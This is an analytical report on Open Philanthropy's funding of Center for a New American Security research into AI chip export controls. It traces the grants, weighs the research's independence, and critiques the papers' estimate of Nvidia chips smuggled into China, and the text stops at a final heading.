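# Open Philanthropy's Funding of AI Chip Security Research at the Center for a New American Security

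## AI chip export controls, the think tank and its funder

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank that studies national security and defence. Since 2022 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has recommended two grants to CNAS, totalling about $13.5 million, for work on artificial intelligence policy. Part of that work concerns AI chips, the data-centre processors that train and run large AI models. CNAS researchers have estimated how many of these chips smugglers bring into China, suggested how the US government could better enforce its ban on selling them there, and proposed security features that designers could build into the chips.

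### Why the United States controls AI chips

US export controls forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a government licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. On 7 October 2022, it extended them to advanced AI chips bound for China. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), BIS gave mainly military reasons, saying that China uses such chips to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to make faster and more accurate military decisions. It also cited surveillance and human rights abuses. The same package restricted the sale of chipmaking equipment to make it harder for China to produce the chips itself.

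Chips are an attractive target for controls because AI developers need so many of them. In CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald estimate that a frontier AI lab at the time needed thousands or even tens of thousands of chips. They argue that limiting smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year would significantly hinder China's development of leading general-purpose models. They worry most that AI could do research usable for biological or chemical weapons, or carry out cyberattacks autonomously.

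Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell call the controls "at best a short-term palliative" in *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, published by CSIS, another Washington think tank. They note that chips are small and made by the millions, and that the restrictions have spurred China into a state-backed effort to make its own. They also point to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model roughly matched leading American models in January 2025.

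Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, interpret the same case differently. DeepSeek developed R1 on chips that Chinese companies could import legally until October 2023, so its success is weak evidence about the stricter rules that followed. They also quote DeepSeek's founder, who said in 2024 that his problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. His remark is fair evidence that the controls hurt, though it does not show that they will keep China behind. The dispute matters to the CNAS work because the value of enforcement research depends mostly on the value of the controls it helps to enforce.

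### Which chips the rules covered

The 2022 rule required a licence to ship chips above fixed performance thresholds to China. Foreign Policy's *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (2023) explains that the ban extended to any chip made with US technology, software or equipment, so a designer could not escape it by moving production abroad.

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, had two products above the thresholds, the A100 and the newer H100. It responded by designing similar chips for Chinese buyers, the A800 and the H800. The 2022 rule's criteria included interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data with one another, and CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia designed its China-specific chips around this limit. Grunewald and Fist estimate that the chips DeepSeek bought in this period had only 10 to 30 percent less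 computing performance than their counterparts outside China.

BIS closed the gap on 17 October 2023. It dropped interconnect speed as a criterion and judged chips by measures including total performance and performance density, which is performance relative to chip area. This brought the A800 and H800 under the ban. Nvidia then sold China a weaker chip, the H20, until the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on it in April 2025, according to the research institute Epoch AI. The department has continued to change its policy since.

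A fixed threshold gives buyers in China more to gain from smuggled chips over time, because chips outside China keep improving while the best chip that a Chinese company may lawfully import stays the same. By the 2023 CNAS paper's estimate, performance per dollar doubles about every two years. By June 2025, according to Grunewald and Fist, the best banned chip was about seven times as powerful for training AI as the best legal import, and two to three times as powerful as the best Chinese chip.

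### How a chip reaches its user, or a smuggler

Nvidia typically sells its chips to partner companies such as Supermicro and Dell, which assemble them into servers, usually with eight chips in each. The server makers sell to the end users, mostly AI laboratories and cloud providers that run data centres, sometimes through one or more layers of distributors and resellers. The buyer, the server maker and Nvidia often negotiate large orders together, but Nvidia may never learn who the buyer is for a small order.

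Smugglers use the far end of this chain. They buy through a company in a country where the sale is lawful and then send the goods on to China, which export officials call diversion. Grunewald and Fist describe a case that the news site The Information reported from interviews with smugglers and Nvidia staff. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, an order worth $120 million, or some $50,000 a chip. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with a website and an email address. The broker also rented space in a Malaysian data centre to hold the chips for some weeks in case Nvidia sent an inspector, after which they went to China.

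Few companies are at the top of the supply chain because Nvidia has, by the two authors' estimate, 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market. All the evidence of AI chip smuggling they had found by mid-2025 involved Nvidia products. Several of the CNAS proposals therefore call for action by a few large companies, which are far easier to find than the hundreds of traders below them.

### What BIS does and why it leans on exporters

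BIS works under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations, and keeps a list of controlled goods called the Commerce Control List. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item, destination, buyer and use. A seller who needs one applies to BIS before shipping, and officials decide whether to allow the sale.

BIS often announces in advance whether it will review license applications under a "presumption of denial," meaning applicants should expect a refusal, or a "presumption of approval," meaning they should expect a license. The 2022 rule set a presumption of denial for goods going to advanced chip factories owned by Chinese companies, and case-by-case review for goods going to multinationals' factories in China.

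Officials can check the facts in person. In a pre-licence check, they verify that the buyer is genuine and the application is true. In a post-shipment verification, they visit to see whether the goods arrived and the buyer is using them as promised. According to the 2023 CNAS paper, BIS carried out about 1,000 such checks worldwide in 2021, and nine in ten were post-shipment verifications.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also act against particular companies. It may put them on the Entity List, which bars anyone from selling controlled US goods to the listed foreign companies and bodies without a licence. The Unverified List is a milder measure for companies whose good faith BIS has not been able to confirm. BIS linked the two lists in October 2022. If a foreign government stalls a check for 60 days, BIS starts to move the company onto the Unverified List, and after a further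 60-day process it may then add the company to the Entity List.

Licensing does little to stop diversion, however. The smuggler in the Malaysian case had no reason to ask for permission to ship to China, and the seller saw an order from Malaysia. Grunewald and Fist call licence reviews "largely irrelevant" to the problem because the ban covers China as a whole, so few people are likely to apply. Once a chip has left the United States, BIS has no reliable way of knowing where it is, or even where it is supposed to be.

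BIS therefore relies on exporters to screen their buyers, look for warning signs and report violations. The law gives exporters only a moderate incentive to look hard. Breaking the rules is a crime only if the exporter does so wilfully. BIS can impose civil penalties on a company that did not know of a violation, but it reportedly hesitates to do so. Grunewald and Fist conclude that a chip company is best off doing the minimum of checks and otherwise knowing as little as possible about where its products end up.

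Nvidia denies that it gains from smuggling and has said that illicit trade would burden its business. This claim has some merit, because the government could respond to widespread smuggling by extending the ban to the transit countries, and Nvidia would then lose lawful customers there. But that loss is uncertain and would come later, while Nvidia earns money from a sale immediately.

### CNAS and its project on AI

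Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded CNAS in 2007. CNAS's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a bipartisan non-profit with 45 to 50 full-time staff, seven research programmes and an operating budget of $13.6 million in fiscal year 2023. The two Open Philanthropy grants together equal about one year of that budget, although they support work over several years. CNAS's founders, leaders and scholars have often moved into senior posts at the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House, which gives its papers a better chance than most of reaching policymakers.

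CNAS takes no positions as an institution, so each paper reflects only its authors' views. Under its own rules, CNAS keeps sole editorial control over its publications, whoever funds them, and it does not lobby.

Most of the chip work comes from the Technology and National Security Program, which Vivek Chilukuri directs. According to CNAS's *Technology & National Security* page, the program aims to help American and allied policymakers "responsibly win and manage the great power competition with China". It covers biotechnology and quantum computing as well as AI.

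Open Philanthropy's money went to a project that spans several programmes. CNAS (2022) launched the AI Safety and Stability Project on 17 August 2022, seven weeks before BIS announced the first chip rule. The project aimed to prevent catastrophic failures of AI systems, improve how the Defense Department tests them, and study "compute governance", the ways in which governments or companies can steer AI by controlling access to computing power, or compute. On its *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Stability* page, CNAS says the project examines which government policies, company actions and technical developments would make compute easier or harder to control. The launch announcement did not mention smuggling, which the project took up only after the ban was in place. CNAS later renamed the project AI Security and Stability.

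### Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz made his fortune by co-founding Facebook and the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Its announcements describe grants as recommended because its staff study and recommend them, while Good Ventures, which remained a separate organisation, normally pays. On 18 November 2025, Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion and chose the new name because it wanted to advise many more donors. It had directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025.

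Coefficient Giving chooses causes by how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts, and how much further progress such money could bring. It has funded work on the risks of AI since 2015. Its staff can measure results for some goals, such as lowering the lead in people's blood. Where they cannot, as with the chance of a catastrophe from bioterrorism, it says it relies more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparisons. The results of AI policy grants are surely also hard to measure, so outsiders are unlikely to find a figure for lives saved or risk averted per dollar.

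The US government, through BIS, wants to keep advanced computing from the Chinese military, while the funder, Coefficient Giving, worries about what powerful AI could do in anyone's hands. Better chip tracking might serve both purposes. Fist and Grunewald made that case in 2023, writing that their proposed measures against smuggling to China would also help against rogue states and terrorists.

### The four papers

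CNAS published four main papers on chip security between 2023 and 2025:

- *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (October 2023), by Fist and Grunewald, estimates how much smuggling could occur and proposes a registry of exported chips with random inspections.
- *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024) sets out how secure features in a chip could enforce or verify rules about its use, an approach known as on-chip governance.
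- *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (December 2024), by Fist, Tao Burga and Chilukuri, asks how the government could bring such features about, and answers with research money, export licensing incentives and technical standards, as CNAS (2024) summarised it.
- *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (June 2025), by Grunewald and Fist, estimates the smuggling of 2024 and makes six recommendations for stopping it.

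Judging this funding requires establishing first who paid for what, then whether the work is sound and who used it. CNAS thanks Open Philanthropy for supporting the project as a whole, and Grunewald, an author of two of the papers, works for a different organisation, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The smuggling estimates are the hardest part of the work to assess because smugglers hide their shipments. Finding out who used the papers means tracing their proposals into bills and rules, but resemblance is weak evidence of influence. For example, Grunewald and Fist recommended in June 2025 that chip designers add a means of verifying a chip's location, but they note that members of both parties had introduced a bill to require it the month before.

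The hardest question is whether the same would have happened without the grants. The 2023 paper built on an earlier IAPS report, *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, which described the smuggling routes, estimated the quantities and proposed six countermeasures. At least some of the research therefore existed before CNAS published on the subject, and CNAS may mainly have added an audience in Washington.

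## Tracing the grants and testing the independence of the work

Open Philanthropy began supporting CNAS in 2017, five years before its first large grant there for AI policy. The early money went to Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, who had drafted a manuscript on the risks advanced technologies pose to the US government. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security* explained that $260,000 would let him finish it, host a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. He published *Technology Roulette*, a report on managing the risk of losing control of advanced technology. In 2018 Open Philanthropy added $400,352 so that he could take its ideas to more American officials and to security leaders abroad.

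Three small AI grants followed. One was $24,350 for CNAS to plan possible projects on AI governance. Another was $116,744 for work by Paul Scharre, who according to Open Philanthropy was CNAS's director of studies by 2023. The third was $101,187 for a working group of experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe. Open Philanthropy said the group would study confidence-building measures for military AI, which are steps that keep states from entering a conflict through miscalculation.

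| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | $260,000 | Danzig's manuscript, workshop and speeches |
| September 2018 | $400,352 | Danzig's outreach to officials |
| 2020 | $24,350 | Planning of AI governance projects |
| October 2020 | $116,744 | Scharre's projects on AI and security |
| 2021 | $101,187 over 18 months | Working group on military AI |
| July 2022 | $5,149,398 over three years | AI policy and governance |
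| 2025 | $8,324,325 over three years | AI policy and governance |

The table leaves out $250,000 for a report on the lessons of COVID-19. The five grants before 2022 come to about $900,000, or 6 percent of the table's total.

Open Philanthropy first listed the July 2022 grant at $4,816,710, then raised it by about $333,000, or 7 percent, in April 2024. The original amount and the new total of about $5.15 million describe the same grant, so adding them would count the original amount twice. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security* gives the higher figure. Good Ventures describes the 2025 grant of $8.3 million as following the 2022 support.

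The 2022 grant averages about $1.7 million a year and the 2025 grant about $2.8 million, roughly 60 percent more. Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*, a funding profile based on American non-profits' annual tax filings, supports the 2022 figure. It lists two payments from the Good Ventures Foundation in 2023 and 2024, which total $3,452,529, or about $1.7 million each on average. The rest of the 2022 grant would cover about one more payment of that size.

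Good Ventures is the largest of the 32 grantmakers in that profile, which covers 2019 to 2024, followed by the Smith Richardson Foundation with $2.1 million. Companies and governments do not file these forms, so the ranking covers only part of CNAS's income, and it is better to compare the grants with the whole budget. CNAS spent $13.8 million in 2024, according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*, a profile on an advocacy site that tracks non-profits. At that level of spending, the 2022 grant covered about 12 percent of costs each year and the 2025 grant would cover about 20 percent. CNAS could probably survive losing a fifth of its budget, but it would have to cut staff or projects, so it has a reason to care what the funder thinks when a grant comes up for renewal.

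### Linking the money to the papers

Open Philanthropy describes both large grants as support for "work related to artificial intelligence policy and governance" and does not mention chips. The best public evidence connecting the money to a particular paper is therefore the passage where its authors or publisher thank their funders.

| Paper | Authors and where they worked | Funders thanked |
|---|---|---|
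| *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (October 2023) | Fist (CNAS), Grunewald (IAPS) | Open Philanthropy |
| *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024) | Onni Aarne (IAPS), Fist and Caleb Withers (CNAS) | None in the web summary |
| *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (December 2024) | Fist (Institute for Progress, adjunct at CNAS), Burga (IAPS fellowship), Chilukuri (CNAS) | Fathom; DALHAP Investments, via RAND |
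| *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (June 2025) | Grunewald (IAPS), Fist (Institute for Progress, adjunct at CNAS) | Open Philanthropy |

The two smuggling papers, CNAS's from 2023 and Grunewald and Fist's from 2025, both credit Open Philanthropy with making "this project" possible. The phrase may refer to the paper or to the wider AI Safety and Stability Project, but either way the grant clearly helped pay for the work.

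The 2022 grant probably paid for part of CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), but this is an inference from the report's subject and authors. On-chip governance is part of the compute research that Open Philanthropy was already supporting at CNAS, and Fist and Withers worked there.

The December 2024 paper had different backers. CNAS (2024) thanks "Fathom and DALHAP Investments Ltd (via The RAND Corporation)" and does not mention Open Philanthropy. Fist once worked for an AI hardware company called Fathom Radiant, but the similar name is no evidence that this company paid for the paper. A list of work funded by the two large grants should omit this paper or at least mark it as doubtful. The grants also supported work beyond the four papers, since CNAS credits Open Philanthropy in a 2025 report on global compute.

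All four papers came out during the three-year term of the first large grant, which began in July 2022. That $5.1 million grant is therefore much more likely to have funded them, and the $8.3 million grant mostly pays for later work. Dividing $13.5 million by the four papers would badly overstate their cost.

The share of the 2022 grant that went to chips is unknown. By 2025 CNAS listed five aims for the project, including compute governance and two that concerned how China and Russia make decisions about AI and stability. An equal split among the five would have given compute governance about $1 million over three years, but the real split could be very different. Chip smuggling is also only one subject within compute governance.

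Open Philanthropy has specified chips in a grant when it wanted to fund work on chips alone. Good Ventures' *Institute for Security and Technology* records a March 2025 grant of $240,597 to that institute, another think tank, to study why companies fail to comply with chip export controls and to design an enforcement programme that several agencies would run together. IST (2025) announced the project in May with Open Philanthropy's name in the headline. A funder can judge such a grant by whether the stated work was done. It is harder to hold CNAS or Open Philanthropy to a result on chips, because the CNAS grants largely let CNAS choose its subjects within AI policy.

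### Authors on other payrolls

CNAS published the chip papers, but people whose main jobs were elsewhere did much of the writing. Fist was a fellow at CNAS when he led the 2023 paper, with Grunewald as co-author. By June 2025 he was an adjunct there and directed emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, so neither he nor Grunewald had his main post at CNAS. IAPS presented their second smuggling paper, from 2025, as a collaboration with CNAS. CNAS (2024) also released the on-chip report jointly with IAPS. Its lead author, Aarne, was an IAPS consultant who had earlier studied compute governance at the non-profit Rethink Priorities, according to CNAS's *Onni Aarne*.

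Open Philanthropy also funds IAPS. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, an entry in an online database of grants, lists a 2025 grant of $11,510,081 over two years for general support, which IAPS can spend as it sees fit. That is about $5.8 million a year, twice the yearly rate of the latest CNAS grant. Open Philanthropy had also supported IAPS in April 2024.

Because of this second stream of money, the table of funders may not show all of Open Philanthropy's support. Burga did his part of the December 2024 paper on an IAPS fellowship, some months after that earlier IAPS grant, so Open Philanthropy may have helped pay for a paper in which CNAS credits only other funders. It may also have supported Grunewald's work on the 2025 paper through both his employer and his publisher.

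IAPS was a project of Rethink Priorities, its fiscal sponsor (an established charity that receives and manages money for a project). A notice of this arrangement appears on the IAPS site beside *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (Burga, 2025), a short post about the CNAS paper. A search for grants under IAPS's name alone could miss money that a donor recorded under Rethink Priorities. A full account would also have to include any grants to the Institute for Progress, where Fist was working by 2024.

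The research therefore cost more than CNAS's share, and the credit belongs to several organisations. CNAS contributed staff time, including Fist's at first, as well as editing, a publications team and a name that defence officials know. If CNAS had refused the money, IAPS could still have published estimates of smuggling, as it did on its own in October 2023, but the papers might have had fewer readers in Congress and the Pentagon.

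The overlap extends to the people who checked the drafts. Scharre reviewed the 2023 paper, and he and Chilukuri gave feedback on the 2025 one. In December 2024, Fist, Burga and Chilukuri thanked thirteen people for comments, including Aarne, Grunewald and Withers, who wrote the other chip papers, and Gabriel Kulp, lead author of a RAND report on similar mechanisms. These reviewers know the subject well and can catch technical mistakes, but they are less likely to question whether chip controls are worth enforcing. For the 2023 paper, Fist and Grunewald also consulted unnamed export control experts in government and industry.

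### Why the funder pays for chip policy

Open Philanthropy explained its first grant to CNAS most fully. It wrote in 2017 that it funded Danzig mainly because of "our broad alignment" with many of his concerns. Open Philanthropy and Danzig both thought the national security community should spend more time on emerging risks and on accidents with sophisticated technology. It also thought his experience made him a good person to spread that message among security officials. For the 2022 and 2025 grants, which were many times larger, it published a single sentence of justification, stating that the work fell within its focus on the potential risks of advanced AI.

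The best guide to Open Philanthropy's interest in chips is a list of tentative ideas for US AI policy that Luke Muehlhauser published in 2023. Muehlhauser was the staff member who investigated the small grants for AI governance planning and for Scharre's projects. His ideas included requiring security features in the most advanced chips, tracking where such chips are, and licensing large clusters of them. He hoped such policies would improve the odds of a good outcome from very powerful AI, wherever developers build it. Keeping chips out of China is one use of the same tools.

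Within a year of that list, CNAS had published proposals for a chip registry and for security modules in chips. CNAS had made compute governance part of its project in August 2022, before the list appeared, and IAPS researchers were working on the same questions, so the match is only weak evidence that CNAS was carrying out the funder's plan. The ideas seem to have circulated among a fairly small group of people who funded, wrote and reviewed each other's work, which makes it hard to say who first persuaded whom. It also gave the funder reason to expect proposals it would like without asking for them.

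### The Anthropic argument

The most direct challenge to the independence of the research concerns Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. The argument has three steps:

- Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for much of Open Philanthropy's giving, has a stake in Anthropic.
- Anthropic favours strict chip controls and stands to gain from them, because they weaken its Chinese competitors.
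- Research on enforcing the controls therefore serves Anthropic's interests, and its conclusions deserve less trust.

Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. How serious a conflict of interest this creates depends on the size of his holding and who would receive the proceeds. If the shares are set aside for charity, he has little to gain personally from a rise in Anthropic's value, but a conflict would remain because his philanthropy would have more to spend.

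Anthropic has also publicly supported the controls. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for them after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. A shortage of chips in China would help Anthropic and every other American AI developer. Anthropic's share of the benefit from any one CNAS paper is small and indirect.

The last step is the weakest. Open Philanthropy funded CNAS's work on technological risk from 2017, four years before Anthropic existed. Concern about powerful AI could explain both the investment and the grants, without one being a means to the other. Some of the proposals also fit badly with a plan to protect an American AI company. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, Aarne, Fist and Withers suggest that the government might relax its policy of refusing licences for lower-risk customers in China if chip designers add the right security features. They also want chips that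 can verify how much computation an AI developer used to train a model, which would expose Anthropic to the same scrutiny as its rivals.

The 2025 smuggling paper is easier to criticize, since a competitor of Chinese laboratories would want tighter enforcement. In the acknowledgements, Grunewald and Fist name Open Philanthropy as their funder but do not mention Moskovitz's investment. They could easily have disclosed it in a sentence, which would have let readers weigh the connection for themselves. Even so, a financial interest behind a grant does not make an estimate wrong, and the estimates and proposals need to be checked on their merits.

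### CNAS's rules and its other donors

CNAS says on its support page that it asserts its editorial control in the letter accepting each contribution. It refuses money from social-welfare organisations that mainly do political work, and it generally refuses anonymous gifts, with exceptions for individuals. It also lists its donors every year. These are useful protections against a funder who wants to rewrite a draft.

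Rules about editorial control do less to limit a donor's influence over the choice of subject. CNAS also promises to use donors' money "in accordance with their wishes", so a donor can pay for research on smuggling and leave other questions unfunded. A donor can also pick people who already agree with it, as Open Philanthropy openly did with Danzig. An author can then write what he believes, without interference, and still produce what the funder hoped to read. Choosing subjects and people is a more plausible way to influence the chip papers than putting pressure on their authors, and rules about editorial control can't prevent it.

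Other donors pull in other directions. The CNAS list for October 2022 to September 2023 groups them by size:

| Contribution | Donors with an interest in chips or AI |
|---|---|
| $500,000 and above | Open Philanthropy |
| $250,000 to $499,999 | Google.org |
| $100,000 to $249,999 | Qualcomm, SK hynix America, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon Web Services |
| $50,000 to $99,999 | Intel, Semiconductor Industry Association |
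| $25,000 to $49,999 | Applied Materials, Apple |

Qualcomm, Intel and SK hynix make or design chips, Applied Materials makes equipment for chip factories, and the Semiconductor Industry Association lobbies for the American industry. Many firms in this business lose sales when the government restricts exports to China. Based on the size bands, these five donors gave a total of between $325,000 and $750,000. Even the higher figure is less than half of what Open Philanthropy's grant provided in an average year. Nvidia, which has the most to lose from stricter enforcement, is not on the list.

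The list offers some evidence that corporate donors do not dictate the results, because the chip papers recommend that chip companies accept more checks and more cost. But companies have their own way to influence CNAS, which tells prospective corporate partners that they can "shape strategic policy conversations". A reader who distrusts research funded by Open Philanthropy should be equally suspicious of a CNAS paper that suits Intel or Microsoft.

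Other donors have funded AI work at CNAS. Carnegie Corporation's *Center for a New American Security* (2018) describes a two-year project on AI and international security that began four years before the large Open Philanthropy grant. Founders Pledge's *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response* records $156,770 to improve how the US government detects and responds to threats from advanced AI. So CNAS would probably have done some AI research without Open Philanthropy. But the Founders Pledge grant equals only about 6 percent of one year's funding from the 2025 grant, so Open Philanthropy would be difficult to replace.

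CNAS's government funding has also become less certain. An Air Force office in the Defense Department was one of four donors in CNAS's top band in fiscal 2023. According to InfluenceWatch, the department announced in 2026 that it would limit its ties with several Washington think tanks, including CNAS. If CNAS loses income from the department as a result, it will rely more on Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

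A wider complaint is that Open Philanthropy supports so many of the people working on AI policy in Washington that its own view can look like a consensus. The complaint has some merit in chip enforcement. Open Philanthropy has paid for work at CNAS, IAPS and the Institute for Security and Technology, and researchers at CNAS and IAPS write papers together. Each group may have reached its views honestly, but their agreement should count for less than agreement among three groups with separate funders and staff. A congressional aide looking for a second opinion on a CNAS estimate would learn more from a chip company's engineers or a critic of the controls than from IAPS.

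## Estimating how many chips are smuggled into China

Grunewald and Fist estimated in June 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their median estimate was about 140,000, and they thought it more likely than not that the total exceeded 100,000. They built a model that extrapolates from press reports and online advertisements, rather than counting chips or adding up confirmed cases. They offered the result to help policymakers set priorities until better data exist.

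### The evidence behind the estimate

The paper first notes that traders in China have passed American technology on to prohibited buyers before. According to customs data that Nikkei Asia analysed, more than $570 million worth of US chips went from China to Russia in 2022 despite sanctions, up from $51 million in 2021.

The paper also considers demand for American chips. Of the 22 notable AI models developed exclusively in China by 2025 for which the hardware is known, only two were trained on Chinese chips. This is good evidence that Chinese developers prefer American chips but weak evidence of smuggling, because Chinese companies could lawfully buy the A800 and H800, and later the H20, for much of the period. Neither precedent nor demand shows how many chips were smuggled.

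In 2023 reporters found sellers moving tens of chips at a time, mostly A100s that could have come from stocks bought before the ban. By 2024 the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times, The Information and the Financial Times were describing brokers who sold hundreds or thousands. Most of those chips were H100s, which Nvidia launched after the controls took effect, so they could not have come from old stocks. One order was for the 2,400 chips that went through the Malaysian shell company, and another was worth $103 million. Gregory Allen told the House science committee in written testimony that The Information had interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals above $100 million. At the $50,000 a chip paid in the Malaysian case, eight $100 million deals would come to about 16,000 chips.

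Grunewald and Fist describe the press evidence as "totaling tens to hundreds of thousands of chips". The individual deals are far below the top of that range. The main support for a six-figure number is a Chinese start-up founder's claim to the Financial Times in 2024 that there were more than 100,000 H100s in China. The founder may have known the market well, but this was one person's guess, and nobody could observe the total directly.

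The last kind of evidence comes from the paper's own search for H100s and H200s on the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba and the Chinese shopping sites JD.com and Taobao. The search found 132 listings, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. Some sellers on Baidu Tieba stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to every listing gives 57 × 1,200 plus 75 × 400, or about 98,000 chips, which the paper rounds to 100,000.

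They warn that these data are "patchy and likely unreliable". Some listings were probably fake or offered counterfeits, while the biggest deals probably never appeared online because large buyers negotiate directly with suppliers. The total is also uncertain because only some sellers stated their stock, brokers can advertise chips they haven't bought yet, and two brokers can advertise the same chips. The paper uses the listings mainly as proof that a market exists, and they do support that. Prices are further evidence of a market. Smuggled chips typically sold for about 1.3 times the manufacturer's suggested price, and buyers waited weeks rather than months, so supply cannot have been very tight.

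The paper's supporting argument about Nvidia's revenue from Singapore should carry little weight. Singapore accounted for 18 percent of revenue in Nvidia's 2024 accounts, and the paper argues from this that a reasonable share of those chips were really going to China. But a footnote gives Nvidia's explanation that customers used Singapore for billing, and that shipments there made up less than 2 percent of revenue.

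### How the simulation works

A Monte Carlo simulation estimates a range for a result that depends on several uncertain quantities. The modeller sets a range for each quantity, and a computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. For example, one run might pick 60 sellers who each sell 90 chips a month, which gives 60 × 90 × 12, or 64,800 chips a year. Another might pick 110 sellers who each sell 400 chips a month, which gives 528,000. The median is the result that half of the runs exceed, and a 90 percent interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent of runs. The method combines the uncertainties correctly, but the result may still be wrong if the modeller's ranges are wrong.

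Grunewald and Fist modelled two pathways. In the first, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries, relabel them and ship them to traders in China. The yearly total is the number of sellers in China, times the chips each sells in a month, times 12.

The estimate of the number of sellers has a fairly firm basis. The Wall Street Journal found about 70 distributors advertising banned chips in July 2024 and verified 25 of them. Searches done for the paper found a similar number. The paper assumes that the true number could be half or double that, and uses a 90 percent interval of 38 to 150.

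The volume per seller is much less certain. The press reports imply an average of roughly 200 chips per seller per year, or 17 a month. The paper uses this figure as the bottom of its range and sets the top at 1,000 a month, the level implied by the larger regular orders. Seventy sellers at the press average would move 14,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of the two ranges (the square root of the low end times the high end) are about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month, which give roughly 118,000 chips a year. This total is higher almost entirely because it assumes a larger volume per seller.

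| Sellers | Chips per seller per month | Chips per year |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 130 | 59,000 |
| 150 | 130 | 234,000 |
| 75 | 17 | 15,000 |
| 75 | 1,000 | 900,000 |

Moving from the lowest to the highest number of sellers multiplies the total by four, while doing the same for volume multiplies it by nearly 60.

There was good reason to assume a higher average than the 200 chips per seller per year in press reports. A few very large sellers can account for most of a market, and reporters described single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. An average of 200 can hardly include many sellers of that size. But adding those three deals to 67 sellers at 200 chips each still gives only about 23,000. To reach 100,000, 70 sellers would have to average about 1,430 chips a year, seven times the press figure. Professional smugglers whom no reporter has found could make up the difference, and the paper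 suggests that such operations may exist, but there is no direct evidence for that part of the total.

### Checking the distributions

A simulation requires both a range and the probability of each value within it. The paper's appendix does not specify the shape of either distribution or the confidence level of the volume range. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a later estimate that borrows part of the CNAS model, specifies some of these details. It treats the number of sellers as lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and the volume range as a 95 percent interval.

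If both quantities follow lognormal distributions, the shell-company pathway alone has a median of about 118,000 chips and a 90 percent interval of roughly 19,000 to 750,000. Epoch AI reports a median of 136,000 and an interval of 17,000 to 772,000 for the full CNAS model. The results are close enough to suggest that the original model works similarly. Under the lognormal assumption, uncertainty about volume accounts for about 86 percent of the variance on a logarithmic scale.

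The reconstruction also gives a probability of about 56 percent that more than 100,000 chips came through this pathway. That fits the paper's phrase "more likely than not", but not its stronger statement elsewhere that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000. The weaker wording is therefore the better one to use when citing the estimate.

Epoch AI also criticises how the CNAS model uses the volume range. Each run draws a single average and applies it to every seller, but the range comes mostly from the sales of individual sellers, which vary more than their average does. One seller could plausibly sell 1,000 chips a month, but a market of 75 sellers averaging 1,000 is much harder to believe. The single draw therefore makes the interval too wide. Drawing a separate volume for each seller would make it too narrow, because the high and low draws would cancel out. Epoch AI's own model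 is a compromise in which sellers differ from one another but also share good and bad years.

A model that adds up every seller's volume could also count the same chips twice, because a small trader may buy them from a large smuggler and then resell them.

### The cloud-company pathway

In the second pathway, smugglers set up real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia. The companies buy chips in bulk from server makers or Nvidia, keep some to serve genuine customers, and send the rest to China. Local demand for cloud computing gives them a plausible reason to order so many chips.

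| Input | Assumed range | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies involved | 1 to 10 | About 10 suitable firms in each of four countries, of which at most a quarter smuggle |
| Chips bought by each per year | 10,000 to 100,000 | Larger orders would attract press attention |
| Share sent on to China | 40 to 99 percent | An almost empty data centre would look suspicious |

Multiplying the geometric midpoints gives about 63,000 chips a year, but there is even less evidence for these inputs than for the sellers' volumes. The paper does not identify any cloud company known to have smuggled chips in 2024. Its four countries are Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam, which leaves out Malaysia, the transit country in that year's best-documented case.

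Grunewald and Fist then gave a 75 percent chance that the shell-company pathway was the only major one in 2024, a 20 percent chance that smugglers used both pathways, and a 5 percent chance that the whole framework was wrong, which they modelled as random noise. Because the cloud-company pathway enters only a fifth of the runs, it raises the median modestly, from about 118,000 to about 140,000 chips.

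They expect the numbers to understate how hard large-scale smuggling is, because they looked for ways it could succeed rather than ways it could fail.

### Why the figure rose so much after 2023

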